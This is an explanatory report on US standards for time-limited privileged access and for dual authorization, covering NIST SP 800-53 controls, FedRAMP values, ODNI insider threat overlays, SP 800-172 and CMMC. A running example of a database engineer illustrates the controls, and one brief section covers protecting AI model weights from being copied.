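# Standards and recommendations requiring time-bound and multi-party privileged access

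## What time-bound and multi-party privileged access mean

Privileged access lets a person or program change a system's security or reach its most sensitive data. A system administrator who can create accounts has it, and so does a backup program that can read every file on a server. Nobody can run a large computer system without it, but intruders and dishonest employees also want it. Many government standards, audit standards and research papers therefore recommend that this access end automatically after a set time, require more than one person's approval, or both. The recommendations differ a good deal in how firm they are and how much they leave the organization to decide.

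### One repair under two arrangements

Suppose an engineer needs administrator rights for about two hours to repair a company's main database. At many companies, she already has them because her account was added to the administrators' group in her first week and never removed. She keeps those rights after the repair, and even while she is on leave. This is standing privilege, meaning privileged access that a person or program holds all the time, whether or not it is in use.

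Now suppose her account has no special rights on an ordinary day. She files a request that names the database, the reason and the two hours. A colleague responsible for the system reads and approves the request. Software then adds the rights to her account and removes them when the two hours are up. Time-bound access is access that ends automatically like this, after a set period, session or task. Just-in-time elevation means granting privileged access when it is needed and removing it afterwards. It is also just-enough access if the grant covers only this database and only the commands needed for the repair. Companies often use a privileged access management (PAM) tool for this, which stores privileged credentials, grants them on request and records their use.

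*Advancing Zero Trust Maturity Throughout the User Pillar* (2023), a guidance sheet from the US National Security Agency, combines just-in-time and just-enough access into a single policy. The agency recommends this policy for highly sensitive resources, calling it "highly effective at reducing abuses and containing adversary access", but cites no measurements to support the claim.

The industry calls the end state zero standing privilege, which Security Magazine describes as every account having no access by default. Approval alone does not achieve this because, as the security vendor CrowdStrike points out, a workflow that approves access with no end date only defers the problem. Cloud Security Alliance's *zero standing privileges the essentials* sorts the controls into time, entitlements and approval, and the engineer's request had all three (a two-hour limit, access to one database, and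 approval from one colleague). A standard can include any one of these controls without the others.

Break-glass access is an emergency route that bypasses normal approval and leaves a log for someone to review afterwards. An engineer might need it if a database fails at night and no approver answers the phone. Several standards have separate rules for it.

### Accounts, permissions and sessions

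A rule that access must expire can apply to an account, a permission or a session, and the protection differs in each case.

An account is the identity under which someone logs in. If a contractor's account expires on 30 June, the contractor cannot log in on 1 July. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), a catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers this case. Under its entry AC-2(2), temporary and emergency accounts shut off automatically after a period the organization chooses, so the timing does not depend on when an administrator acts.

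A permission is something an account may do. An engineer's account might last ten years, while her permission to administer a database lasts two hours. NIST describes this pattern under AC-2(6), dynamic privilege management, where identities stay fairly constant and privileges change as the work requires.

A session is one continuous login. AC-12 in the same catalogue requires the system to end sessions automatically under conditions the organization sets, such as a period of inactivity. This alone restricts access very little, because the engineer can log in again and continue if she still has the permission.

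A permission can end while a session continues. NIST notes under AC-3(8) that when someone leaves a group, the system might not withdraw their access to a file until they next open it. An engineer whose permission lapses at four o'clock could therefore keep a live administrator connection until five. Processes can also continue after a session ends, because AC-12 exempts any that the user created specifically to keep running. Enforcing a two-hour limit therefore requires removing the permission, closing open sessions and dealing with any processes still running. The *Privileged Identity Playbook* (2022), guidance for federal agencies from the US General Services Administration and its partners, includes among its objectives separate limits on how long a privileged login lasts and how long the account stays valid.

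Periodic review is the older substitute for expiry. GSA recommends reviewing privileged access at least every 30 days and removing it within 24 hours once a user no longer needs it. But a review only works if somebody notices the unneeded access, which could remain for most of a month before the next review. With an expiry date, access ends unless someone renews it.

### Two people, two roles, two proofs of identity

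Dual authorization, or two-person control, is a technical rule that allows an action to run only after two authorized people approve it. Multi-party authorization is the general case, in which two or more people must approve the action.

The engineer's colleague approved the grant, which let her run any command within it on her own for the next two hours. Dual authorization, as NIST defines it in AC-3(2), instead requires approval of the command itself, so if she tries to delete a table, the deletion waits for a second person. An insider with a plausible reason for the request can get a grant approved quite easily. Approval of each action is harder to get past but much more tedious for everyone.

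How much the second person must understand is a further question. The glossary entry NIST's *dual authorization* calls for the presence and actions of at least two authorized people, each able to detect an incorrect or unauthorized step in the task. An approver who cannot follow the command does not meet that test. Pedersen (2017), in *Two-Person Control*, a history of the practice for Sandia National Laboratories, which works on US nuclear weapons, describes an experimental system that goes further still. Potter, Bellovin and Nieh built it so that two administrators had to make the same change separately, each on a copy of the system, before the change took effect. When they asked test users to plant a back door of any kind, every user chose a different one. No two changes matched, and the system caught them all. (Two administrators who agreed on a back door beforehand would have got it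 through.)

Separation of duties means that different people hold different roles. NIST's entry for it, AC-5, gives the example that staff who administer access control should not also administer the audit logs. Each person still acts alone within their role, and no command requires a second person. People confuse separation of duties with two-person control partly because industries use the terms differently. Pedersen found that banks and information technology firms say "segregation" or "separation" of duties for what he calls two-person control.

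Multifactor authentication checks the identity of only one person, who must supply at least two of three things: something known (a password), something held (a hardware key) and something bodily (a fingerprint). This makes impersonation harder. NSA gives the example of the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel pipeline operator, in which attackers used a compromised password to get in through an old remote-access system that had no second factor. Multifactor authentication doesn't stop a dishonest engineer from misusing her own access, because she can pass the identity check.

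Two-person control is older than computers and the nuclear weapons most people associate it with. Pedersen traces it to at least 1855, when a British railway company carried gold from London towards Paris in safes with two locks that took different keys, and arranged the keys so that nobody could open the safes on the train. Thieves still opened them, using wax impressions of both keys and help from railway employees. In 1904, a committee of the American Bankers' Association advised safe-deposit companies to have two people present when opening and closing their vaults, largely to protect the companies from customers' claims. The earliest nuclear document in Pedersen's history is a presidential memorandum of June 1962 on locks that would keep a lone individual, among others, from using a weapon. Pedersen suggests that other industries copied the banks, but found no documents from 1914 to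 1962 that show how.

### What each limit stops

GSA divides the misuse of privileged access into account compromise, where someone else uses the account, and insider threat, where the rightful holder causes harm through malice, carelessness or accident. Time limits mainly help with account compromise, while second approvers mainly help with insider threat.

NSA cites a finding from the telecoms company Verizon that more than 80% of breaches due to hacking involved lost or stolen credentials. If the engineer holds standing privilege, a thief with her credentials can use it during any of the 168 hours in a week. If she holds it only for one two-hour repair a week, the thief has about 1% of that time. This figure is optimistic because it assumes that the thief can't file a request in her name, which is one reason to have a human approver, and isn't already on her laptop waiting for the two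 hours to begin. Two hours is also plenty of time to create a hidden administrator account for later, one of the outcomes GSA warns about, so time limits depend on another control that prevents people from using short-term access to gain lasting access.

A second approver stops a lone insider and catches some honest mistakes, such as a single command that deletes everything. Two insiders who collude can defeat this control, so NIST suggests rotating approvers to make collusion less likely. Coercion also defeats it, and Pedersen begins with two examples. In 1983, a gang at the Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow learned from an employee which two guards had the keys and combinations, poured an accelerant over those guards, and left with £26 million in gold. In 2004, another gang took £26.5 million from the Northern Bank in Belfast by holding relatives of two officials who both had vault keys.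 An intruder who controls both approvers' computer accounts can defeat the control without violence.

Delay is the main drawback. NIST tells organizations to weigh the risk of dual authorization where public or environmental safety needs an immediate response. Staff may also resent dual authorization. US government biosecurity advisers repeatedly declined to recommend a mandatory two-person rule for laboratories, citing a general lack of support, even after the FBI came to suspect an Army researcher of the 2001 anthrax mailings.

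### Why model weights are a hard case

Model weights are the learned numbers that encode an AI model's abilities. Training them is expensive, but they are stored in ordinary files, and anyone who copies those files can run the model without the developer's monitoring or restrictions. Anyone who can alter the weights can change how the model behaves.

When the engineer's access expires, she can do no further damage to a database, but she keeps any copy she made of model weights. Just-enough access (letting her run the model but not export it, for example) and a second approver for any export therefore protect weights better than the two-hour limit, because they can stop her from taking the files out during those two hours. RAND, a US research organization, has defined five security levels for weights, SL1 to SL5, according to the attackers that each should stop.

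### Kinds of document and their force

The same sentence can be an order in one document and a suggestion in another.

SP 800-53 is a control catalogue, a list of safeguards from which organizations select. AC-3(2) is a control enhancement, an addition to the base control AC-3. It requires dual authorization for certain privileged commands or other actions, which the organization specifies in a blank called an organization-defined parameter. An organization can therefore meet the wording by listing a single command it rarely runs.

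A catalogue entry becomes a starting requirement when a baseline includes it. A baseline is the set of controls that systems at a given impact level must start with, and the impact level depends on how much harm a breach would do. An overlay then adds controls, removes them or fills in their details for one kind of system. GSA's playbook has an overlay for privileged users in an appendix, but according to its disclaimer, the whole playbook is informative and does not mandate action, even though a government agency published it.

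Government mandates are binding on the organizations they cover. NSA cites two, Executive Order 14028 and National Security Memorandum 8, which direct civilian agencies and the owners of national security systems to plan for zero trust, an approach that does not trust users or devices just because they are inside the network. Such orders apply to government bodies and affect private companies mostly through contracts. To help agencies plan, other offices publish maturity models, which lay out stages of improvement. NSA's model has four stages (preparation, basic, intermediate and advanced), and just-in-time access first appears at the intermediate stage. An agency still at the basic stage is not breaking any rule unless a separate order sets a deadline for reaching the next one.

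Private companies are more likely to face an audit standard, such as ISO 27001 or the payment card industry's PCI DSS. An assessor checks whether the company meets the standard, and the pressure to comply comes from customers, card networks and contracts. The value of a pass depends on how specific the requirement was and which systems the company included in the assessment.

RAND's levels are a research benchmark based on expert judgement about what it would take to stop a given attacker. They become binding only when a law, a contract or a company adopts them. A voluntary commitment is a promise that a company publishes, for example that two people must approve any export of weights. The company can usually change the terms, and it risks only its reputation by breaking them, unless a law requires it to do what it has published.

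## Temporary accounts and time limits in NIST SP 800-53

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act and a White House budget office circular require US federal agencies, and contractors that run systems for them, to protect those systems with a minimum set of controls from SP 800-53. National security systems follow separate instructions, and the catalogue is voluntary for private companies with no federal work. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53B) lists the starting sets of controls. They include several time limits, but these mostly apply to temporary accounts, unused accounts and idle sessions. Even under the strictest set, an administrator who regularly uses a permanent account can keep her privileges as long as reviewers agree that she needs them.

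### From catalogue entry to obligation

The agency first rates how much harm would follow if the system lost confidentiality, integrity or availability. Each gets a rating of low, moderate or high, and the highest of the three becomes the system's impact level. Suppose the engineer's database holds public flood warnings. Confidentiality rates low because anyone may read them, but integrity rates high because a false warning could lead to deaths. The database is therefore a high-impact system, and the agency starts from the High baseline.

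The agency then tailors the baseline to fit the system by dropping, replacing or adding controls. NIST requires the system's security plan to record the reason for each dropped control, and responsible officials must approve the plan. Replacing a control can weaken a time limit. Where automation is unavailable or not cost-effective, NIST accepts substitutes such as written procedures, training and more frequent audits, so an agency could argue for closing temporary accounts by hand even though AC-2(2) calls for automatic closure.

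The agency also fills in the values that NIST leaves blank in its controls. NIST treats the chosen value as a permanent part of the control, so the value determines what counts as a failure. A temporary account that stays open for three days breaches AC-2(2) if the agency wrote "24 hours", but complies if it wrote "90 days". Sometimes a law, directive or programme prescribes the value instead.

Assessors then check the system against the completed controls, using the procedures in a companion guide, SP 800-53A (NIST, 2022). Traditionally they assess each control separately and mark it as satisfied or not satisfied. A failed control doesn't automatically take the system out of service, because officials authorize systems by deciding whether the overall risk is acceptable.

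NIST issued the catalogue's current release, 5.2.0, on 27 August 2025 in response to an executive order on cybersecurity. NIST's *Public Comments on SP 800-53 Controls* (2016), a web page last updated in July 2026, lists no later release. The changes in 5.2.0 mostly concern software patches and updates. The only access control entry that changed was AC-1, which covers written policies, and NIST changed only its list of related controls. The time-related controls are therefore unchanged. NIST also reissued the baselines without changes, for consistency.

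### What the time-related controls require

AC-2, the base control for account management, requires organizations to approve new accounts, monitor account use and review accounts at an interval they choose. Its discussion mentions that an account policy can include expiry dates, but the control does not require them.

AC-2(2) requires an automatic end only for temporary and emergency accounts. NIST describes a temporary account as one that an organization opens through its normal procedure for a short-term need. An emergency account is opened quickly in a crisis, perhaps without the normal approvals. The organization can set a different period for each type and chooses whether the system then removes or disables the account. AC-2(2) does not cover the engineer's ordinary account or "accounts of last resort", which an organization keeps for rare occasions such as a network failure.

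AC-2(3) requires an organization to disable accounts of every kind when they have expired, no longer belong to anyone, break policy or have been inactive for too long. The organization sets the inactivity limit and how quickly it must then act. This disables forgotten accounts, which are useful to intruders because nobody is watching them. The inactivity limit does not affect an administrator who logs in every week, but the organization must still disable her account if it expires or breaks policy.

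AC-2(5) requires users to log out when they expect to be inactive for longer than a set period, whereas AC-12 requires the system to end the session. Under AC-12, the organization can choose triggers other than inactivity, such as a time of day or a security incident.

Three enhancements come closer to the just-in-time access in the engineer's example:

- AC-2(6), dynamic privilege management, requires whatever "dynamic privilege management capabilities" the organization specifies. NIST's examples include revoking a privilege at once, without waiting for the user to start a new session, and adjusting privileges automatically when someone changes jobs or works outside normal hours. A grant that expires after two hours would fit the wording, but so would many weaker arrangements.
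- AC-2(7), on privileged accounts, requires the organization to assign privileges by role or by attribute (such as a person's department), monitor the assignments and revoke access when an assignment is "no longer appropriate". It sets no deadline, and has no blank for one.
- AC-2(8), dynamic account management, covers accounts that the system creates while running, for people or programs it did not previously know, and later deactivates. An organization could use this to give the engineer an account that exists only for one repair. Again, the control doesn't set a maximum life.

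AC-2(11) requires the system to enforce conditions on the use of certain accounts. The organization chooses both the accounts and the conditions, and NIST's examples of conditions are particular days, times of day and "specific durations of time". The requirement is easy to overlook because it isn't specifically about privilege.

AC-6, least privilege, allows only the access "necessary to accomplish assigned organizational tasks". AC-6(5) restricts privileged accounts to people or roles that the organization names, but does not limit when they may use those accounts. AC-6(7) requires organizations to periodically review whether users still need their privileges, and to remove or reassign those privileges where necessary.

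| Control | Main requirement | Low | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC-2 | Approve, monitor and review accounts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AC-2(2) | Close temporary and emergency accounts automatically | No | Yes | Yes |
| AC-2(3) | Disable expired, ownerless, non-compliant and inactive accounts | No | Yes | Yes |
| AC-2(5) | Log out before a period of inactivity | No | Yes | Yes |
| AC-2(6) | Manage privileges dynamically | No | No | No |
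| AC-2(7) | Assign, monitor and revoke privileged roles | No | No | No |
| AC-2(8) | Create and deactivate accounts dynamically | No | No | No |
| AC-2(11) | Enforce conditions on account use | No | No | Yes |
| AC-6 | Allow only necessary access | No | Yes | Yes |
| AC-6(5) | Restrict privileged accounts to named people or roles | No | Yes | Yes |
| AC-6(7) | Review privileges periodically | No | Yes | Yes |
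| AC-12 | End sessions automatically | No | Yes | Yes |

The AC-12 row comes from *AC Access Control*, a secondary listing by myctrl.tools. The other rows come from NIST's own baseline table, and the listing matches them. The Low baseline includes account management but no time limits or least privilege. The Moderate and High baselines include limits on accounts and sessions. No baseline includes any of the three dynamic and privileged-account enhancements, so an agency that wants them has to add them itself.

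### FedRAMP's values at High

FedRAMP is the US government programme that certifies cloud services for federal agencies. Until 2026 it set most of the values that SP 800-53 leaves blank, so every provider at a given level had to meet the same ones. FedRAMP's *NIST 800-53 Security Controls Catalog Revision 5* gives the values for its High baseline.

The value for AC-2(2) was that the system disables a temporary account "no more than 24 hours from last use", and Microsoft's *Configure identity access controls to meet FedRAMP High Impact level*, a guide for customers, repeats it. This is a strict inactivity limit, because the clock restarts with each use. If a contractor last uses a temporary account at 5 p.m. on Friday, the system must disable it by 5 p.m. on Saturday, but a contractor who logs in every day could keep the account for a year without breaching this value. To cap the account's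 total life, the provider would also have to give it an expiry date, and AC-2(3) would then require the provider to disable it within 24 hours of that date.

The engineer's permanent account had looser limits. FedRAMP required providers to disable user accounts after 35 days of inactivity, so one login a month was enough to keep hers open. She had to log out if she expected to be inactive for more than 15 minutes. Her device also had to lock after 15 minutes of inactivity, but she could return to work by proving her identity again. She could have at most three privileged sessions open at once. FedRAMP set no value for AC-12, so the provider decided when her sessions should end.

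FedRAMP also required the provider to notify account managers within eight hours if she left or moved to another job, and to disable her account within an hour of discovering that she posed a significant risk. Otherwise, removing her access depended on reviews. FedRAMP required a monthly review of privileged accounts under AC-2, but AC-2 describes this as a check of compliance with the account management rules. The explicit requirement to check whether she still needs her privileges is in AC-6(7), and FedRAMP's minimum for that check was once a year. A provider that met only the minimum could leave an unneeded privilege in place for most of a year.

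FedRAMP is now withdrawing these numbers. In June 2026, it announced in *Initial Outcome of Rev5 Baseline RFCs (RFC-0026 through RFC-0030)* (2026) that it would remove the "vast majority" of its assigned values. Providers will choose their own values based on what their services do, and record them for FedRAMP and agencies to review. The change went well beyond FedRAMP's April proposals, which would have kept the limit of three privileged sessions and added a limit of one for top-level administrators. The final rules set no number for either.

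FedRAMP's *Rev5 Control Guidance*, which contains the new baselines, assigns no values to AC-2(2), AC-2(3), AC-2(5), AC-6(7) or AC-12. According to FedRAMP's *Access Control*, only three controls in the access control family still have assigned values, and these concern which functions, information and software a control covers. Elevate Consult, a consultancy, matches the renamed baselines to the old ones, Class B to Low and Class C to Moderate, which leaves Class D for High. FedRAMP goes further than NIST by including AC-2(7) in Classes C and D, but it leaves out AC-2(6) and AC-2(8).

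FedRAMP gives two reasons for the change. The old values mostly came from defence and homeland security standards that predate those departments' use of commercial cloud services, and they pushed providers towards building separate government versions of their products. They also became a ceiling, because almost no provider tried to do better than the minimum. FedRAMP offers no figures for this, but it seems plausible, since a provider gains little at assessment by promising more than it has to. For temporary accounts, a provider may now set a true maximum life of eight hours, which would be stricter than the old rule, or it may allow 30 days from last use. A reviewer can object to the 30 days, but can no longer cite a FedRAMP limit.

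As of December 2026, both sets of rules are in use. FedRAMP made the new rules optional in July and requires them for new certifications from 1 January 2027. Services that are already certified can wait until the first independent assessment that starts after that date. The revised baselines may not last long either, because FedRAMP will stop accepting new applications under them on 11 June 2027. Their replacement, FedRAMP 20x, relies on broad outcomes. FedRAMP's *Identity and Access Management* (2026) places AC-2(2), AC-2(3) and AC-6(7) under a single outcome, which requires providers to manage the life cycle and privileges of accounts securely "using automation" but sets no time period. Citing "FedRAMP High" as a benchmark, as RAND does in its security levels, is therefore ambiguous unless the version is specified.

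### Standing privilege under the High baseline

The High baseline appears to permit standing privilege if the organization justifies it, reviews it and logs its use. AC-2 requires someone to approve the account, and AC-6(5) requires the organization to name the people or roles that may hold a privileged account. At High, AC-6(3) also limits running certain privileged commands over a network to "compelling operational needs" and requires the organization to record the reason in its security plan. AC-6(7) requires the review, and AC-6(9) requires the logging. An engineer who meets all of these requirements keeps her privileges even when she has no work that needs them.

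However, AC-6 arguably already implies a time limit, because it allows only necessary access. The engineer's repair takes two hours a week, and she does not need administrator rights for any task in the other 166. NIST's discussion of AC-2(11) also describes usage conditions, including limits on duration, as a way to enforce least privilege, and its discussion of AC-2(3) makes a similar point about disabling expired and inactive accounts.

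This is a fair account of the principle, but the wording of the controls mostly supports the permissive reading. AC-6 refers to "assigned" tasks, and a manager can assign the engineer the continuing task of administering the database, which makes continuing access necessary. NIST's discussion of AC-6 covers how high a privilege level should be and whether to create extra roles or accounts, but not how long privileges should last. If privileges ended with each task, there would also be few left to review under AC-6(7). NIST introduces AC-2(6) by contrasting it with systems that use "static accounts and predefined user privileges". If least privilege already ruled out static privileges, it would be odd to make the alternative optional and leave it out of the High baseline.

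An assessor can compare an account's closing time with a 24-hour limit and mark AC-2(2) as satisfied or not. AC-6 does not require the organization to set a duration, so the assessor can rely only on the word "necessary" and the organization's own description of the job. A strict assessor might still, with good reason, fail an organization whose administrators use their rights twice a year, but it would be hard to fail one whose engineer repairs the database every week.

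AC-2(11) complicates the permissive reading, because it is in the High baseline and can carry a time limit. An agency could end standing privilege in practice by specifying that "privileged accounts may be used only during an approved two-hour window." But the control doesn't require that condition, and the agency could instead apply it to a few guest accounts that work only on weekdays. FedRAMP set no value for AC-2(11) at High, even when it was assigning values to most controls.

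The conditions on standing privilege may also be weaker in practice than as written. FedRAMP requires assessors to check AC-2(2), AC-2(3), AC-6 and AC-6(5) every year, but not AC-6(7) or AC-6(9), which require organizations to review privileges and log their use.

### Adding an expiry rule

SP 800-53B lists insider threats and advanced persistent threats (skilled, well-resourced attackers who can stay inside a network for a long time) among the threats that NIST did not design the baselines to address. According to the publication, organizations that face either "likely" need additional controls. Time limits and second approvers are supposed to reduce these threats, so it isn't surprising that the baselines include so little of either measure.

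An organization that wants privileges to expire can require this when it tailors its controls. It could add AC-2(6) and specify that administrator rights end automatically when the approved task ends or after two hours, whichever comes first. It could use AC-2(11) to block privileged accounts outside approved windows, and AC-12 to end any session still open when a window closes. Once the security plan includes these values, they are part of the controls, and an assessor could fail the organization for granting administrator rights for three hours. The organization would also have to add dual authorization under AC-3(2) during tailoring, because NIST leaves it out of every baseline too.

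## Dual authorization in NIST SP 800-53 and the standards built on it

The protection AC-3(2) provides depends on which commands the organization writes in its blank, because NIST doesn't require any particular one. If the agency with the flood-warning database lists only "deleting a table", the engineer needs a second person to delete a table but can still alter every warning in it by herself.

### Filling the blank

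A list of command names leaves gaps because there are usually several ways to do the same damage. An engineer who can't delete a table might overwrite every row, or restore an old backup over it. Since the blank also accepts "actions", the agency could instead require two people for anything that changes more than 100 published warnings. This is harder to build because the software has to determine what a command will do before running it. Long lists also produce more approval requests, and a colleague who receives 50 a day will probably stop reading them.

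An example shows how NIST's advice to rotate approvers can help. Suppose nine colleagues can approve the engineer's requests, and one of them would help her steal data. If she chooses her approver, she can defeat the control every time, but if software picks one at random, her chance is one in nine, provided she can't withdraw and refile the request until she gets her accomplice.

NIST has softened its advice on emergencies. In Revision 4, as reproduced by the security company Tenable, organizations "do not require" dual authorization when public or environmental safety needs an immediate response. The current Revision 5 only tells them to consider the risk of requiring it in those cases. Under the older text, an agency that issues flood warnings would have exempted an engineer who had to withdraw a false one at three in the morning. The agency can now keep requiring a second approver if,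 for example, it always has two people on duty. The advice on rotation and emergencies appears in NIST's discussion of the control, not in the requirement, so an assessor can't fail an organization just because it never rotates its approvers.

### What the system has to check

Revision 4 made "the information system" responsible for enforcing AC-3(2). Revision 5 dropped those words, but this gives an organization only a weak argument that a supervised manual procedure is enough, because the base control, AC-3, covers logical access, which NIST distinguishes from the physical controls elsewhere in the catalogue. To enforce the rule itself, the database has to verify that two people approved the particular action and prevent anyone from running it another way.

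Two approvals can come from one person. STIG Viewer's *The IDPS must enforce dual authorization based on organizational policies and procedures* (2012), a copy of a Defense Department rule for intrusion detection systems, describes dual authorization as needing "two forms of approval", which one person could supply by clicking "confirm" and then retyping a password. NIST requires two authorized individuals, but software that only compares account names can still accept both approvals from the same person. Administrators often have an ordinary account for email and a separate privileged one, so an engineer could file a request from one and approve it from the other. The software therefore needs a record of which accounts belong to the same person, and each person has to log in with credentials that nobody else has.

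The approval must also apply only to the exact command and its target, and it must work only once. Otherwise the engineer could get approval to delete a test table and then delete the real one.

The hardest part of dual authorization is preventing people from bypassing it. An engineer who administers the server might be able to stop the approval software, add a friend to the list of approvers, or connect to the database directly. NIST's AC-3(3), mandatory access control, prevents users from "changing the rules governing access control", although it lets the organization exempt trusted users. Whoever maintains the approval software can switch it off unless changes to it also require two people.

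A ticket approved by a colleague can fail all of these checks. Suppose the ticket reads "database maintenance, Tuesday afternoon". The engineer's rights come from her membership of the administrators' group, and the database doesn't check the ticket, so it would carry out the deletion even if the colleague had refused. An auditor who later compares tickets with logs might notice, but the table would already be gone. A PAM tool can improve on this by withholding the database password until the colleague approves, but he then approves a two-hour session rather than a specific command.

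That may still comply with AC-3(2). An organization could write "granting administrator rights" in the blank. It would then satisfy the control as written if two authorized people approved the grant, regardless of what the engineer did during her two hours of access.

### Audit records, system changes, backups and media

Four other enhancements name the kind of action that needs two people and let the organization choose what it applies to.

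| Enhancement | Action that needs two people | What the organization chooses |
|---|---|---|
| AU-9(5) | Moving or deleting audit records | Which records, and whether to cover moving, deleting or both |
| CM-5(4) | Changing the system | Which components and system-level information |
| CP-9(7) | Deleting or destroying backups | Which backups |
| MP-6(7) | Sanitizing storage media | Which media |

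AU-9(5) protects audit logs, because an administrator who can delete them alone can hide whatever else she did, including bypassing AC-3(2). NIST allows different rules for different types of record, so an agency could let one person move old logs to an archive but require two to delete them.

CM-5(4) applies when someone puts a change into effect. It can cover the approval software itself if the organization lists that software as a component. A familiar version is found in code repositories, where the software blocks a change from being merged until a second programmer has approved it. SPARTA, the Aerospace Corporation's security framework for spacecraft, reproduces CM-5(4).

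CP-9(7) protects backups, since an attacker who destroys both a database and its backups leaves nothing to restore. According to myctrl.tools' *CP-9(7) Dual Authorization For Deletion Or Destruction*, which carries NIST's discussion, both people must have the expertise to judge whether the deletion follows the organization's policy. This is stricter than AC-3(2), which requires only that approvers be "authorized".

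Sanitizing a disk means making its data unrecoverable. *MP-6 Media Sanitization*, an online copy of the control, likewise specifies two technically qualified people for the task. Each can catch the other about to wipe the wrong disk, and either would find it harder to falsely claim that a disk is clean and then take it home.

None of the four covers copying a backup or a database. A thief can copy model weights without deleting or changing anything, so an AI developer that wants two people to approve exports has to name that action under AC-3(2). A draft standard for RAND's SL5 also uses AC-3(2).

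### Separation of duties in the civilian baselines

Under AC-5 (separation of duties), an engineer can delete a table alone, but she can't erase the record of the deletion if another team runs the logs. AC-3(2) would make the deletion wait for a colleague's approval. AC-5 is easier to operate because it avoids that wait, but it relies more on detection and deterrence.

NIST includes AC-5 in its Moderate and High baselines for civilian systems, but includes none of the five dual authorization enhancements in any baseline. For example, a system under the High baseline must test its backups, encrypt them and send copies to another site, according to nist-mapper, a third-party index of the controls. Because the baseline doesn't require dual authorization, one administrator may still be able to delete all the backups.

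Agencies can add controls when they tailor a baseline. The U.S. Department of Education's *Information Technology (IT) System Access Controls (AC) Standard* (2023) records that the department added AC-5 to its own Low baseline.

### National security systems

Classified networks and other national security systems take their baselines from CNSSI 1253, an instruction issued by the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS). The current edition, *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022), sets minimum standards, and departments may require more. *Insider Threat Overlays*, published by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) and dated September 2018, states that the CNSSI 1253 baseline did not select AC-3(2). It refers to the 2014 edition, however, so it doesn't establish what the 2022 edition requires.

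The overlays add AC-3(2) only for copying data from a classified computer or network to removable media such as USB drives. They apply to national security systems at organizations that Executive Order 13587 requires to have an insider threat programme. The rule comes from a White House memorandum of February 2014, eight months after Edward Snowden, a contractor with administrator access, began leaking NSA documents.

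ODNI fills in NIST's blank with "all transfers" of this kind. It says the second person should be appointed in writing, be specifically trained in the review and transfer procedures, and know enough about the information to judge whether the transfer is appropriate.

The memorandum exempts approved internal processes such as encrypted backups, but the value ODNI put in the blank does not. ODNI's guidance also extends the rule to transfers to a less classified network, which the value omits, so an assessor who checks only the value would miss those transfers.

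The overlays do not select AU-9(5) or CM-5(4). ODNI protects audit records in other ways, including separate copies, cryptography and read-only access.

ODNI also sets some time limits. Systems must disable temporary and emergency accounts within 72 hours. This is longer than FedRAMP's old limit of 24 hours, but ODNI's 72 hours apparently don't restart with each use. Administrator accounts that don't support a particular form of login enforcement must expire at least every 60 days. ODNI's guidance on least privilege mentions "limited or defined duration" but gives no number. NIST's discussion of AC-6 doesn't mention duration.

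### Rules for contractors

Contractors often hold controlled unclassified information (CUI), which a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires them to safeguard. SP 800-171, the basic standard for CUI on contractors' own systems, does not require dual authorization. The closest requirement in its Revision 2 is 3.1.4, under which contractors must separate duties "to reduce the risk of malevolent activity without collusion" (quoted in a University of Hawaii list of contractor requirements).

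A supplement, SP 800-172, adds requirements for CUI that skilled, well-resourced attackers are likely to want because it concerns a critical programme or a high value asset. The first edition, *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross, Pillitteri and colleagues, 2021), included dual authorization for critical or sensitive operations as requirement 3.1.1e. "Critical or sensitive" is vague, but an assessor could use it to challenge a contractor who had left out an important operation.

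The final public draft of the next edition, NIST's *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting CUI* (2025), replaced that test with the same blank as AC-3(2). If no agency fills it in, the contractor must. The draft also has separate dual authorization requirements for audit records, system changes, media sanitization and backups, matching the four enhancements in SP 800-53.

In SP 800-53, NIST says that AC-3(2) reduces the risk from insiders, and in the draft it broadens that group to include "adversaries who have obtained credentials". An outsider who has stolen the engineer's password still needs a second person's approval, so dual authorization also offers some protection against account compromise, unless the approver trusts any request made in the engineer's name.

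NIST released the final version of *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information*, Revision 3, on 13 May 2026 (Pillitteri and Ross, 2026). Its requirements are binding only when an agency puts them into a contract, grant or other agreement, and Pillitteri and Ross do not expect agencies to select all of them.

The Defense Department made its selection in the federal regulations for the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), its program for checking contractors' security. CMMC Level 2 has the same requirements as SP 800-171 Revision 2, so it includes separation of duties but not dual authorization. Level 3, the highest, adds 24 requirements from the 2021 edition of SP 800-172. The added access control requirements are 3.1.2e, which limits system access to equipment that the organization owns, provides or issues, and 3.1.3e, which covers secure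 transfers between security domains. The department left out 3.1.1e, which requires dual authorization.

Level 3 contractors must already run a security operations centre around the clock, though some of its staff can be remote or on call, so staffing is not an obvious explanation. The department did keep one requirement aimed at insiders, 3.9.2e. It requires contractors to protect their systems if adverse information emerges about someone with access to CUI, so it doesn't cover an employee whom nobody yet suspects.

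Revision 3 has not changed Level 3, because the CMMC rule in the eCFR still refers to the February 2021 edition. The department intends to update the requirements through further rulemaking, according to *Contractors Should Prepare as NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. Until then, an agency that wants a contractor to use dual authorization has to write it into the contract separately.

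## CISA's Zero Trust Maturity Model and the federal mandate M-22-09

The High baseline in SP 800-53 lets administrators keep their privileges permanently as long as someone reviews them periodically. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which leads on security for US civilian agencies, treats this as a starting point that agencies should move beyond. Its *Zero Trust Maturity Model* (2023) describes four stages of improvement, and privileged access starts to expire at the second. But the model is only guidance, and the binding White House memorandum, M-22-09, doesn't require privileged access to expire.

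### Five pillars and four stages

Zero trust is based on the assumption that an intruder may already be on the organization's network. The system therefore checks the person, the device and the circumstances of each access request, and grants only the access the task needs.

CISA divides an agency's security into five pillars: identity, devices, networks, applications and workloads, and data. Three "cross-cutting capabilities" apply to all five: visibility and analytics (collecting and studying logs), automation and orchestration (having software carry out routine steps), and governance (setting and enforcing policy). Each pillar contains several functions, and CISA describes each function at four stages, named Traditional, Initial, Advanced, and Optimal. Pillars can progress at different speeds, so an agency that calls itself Advanced may still be at Traditional for privileged access.

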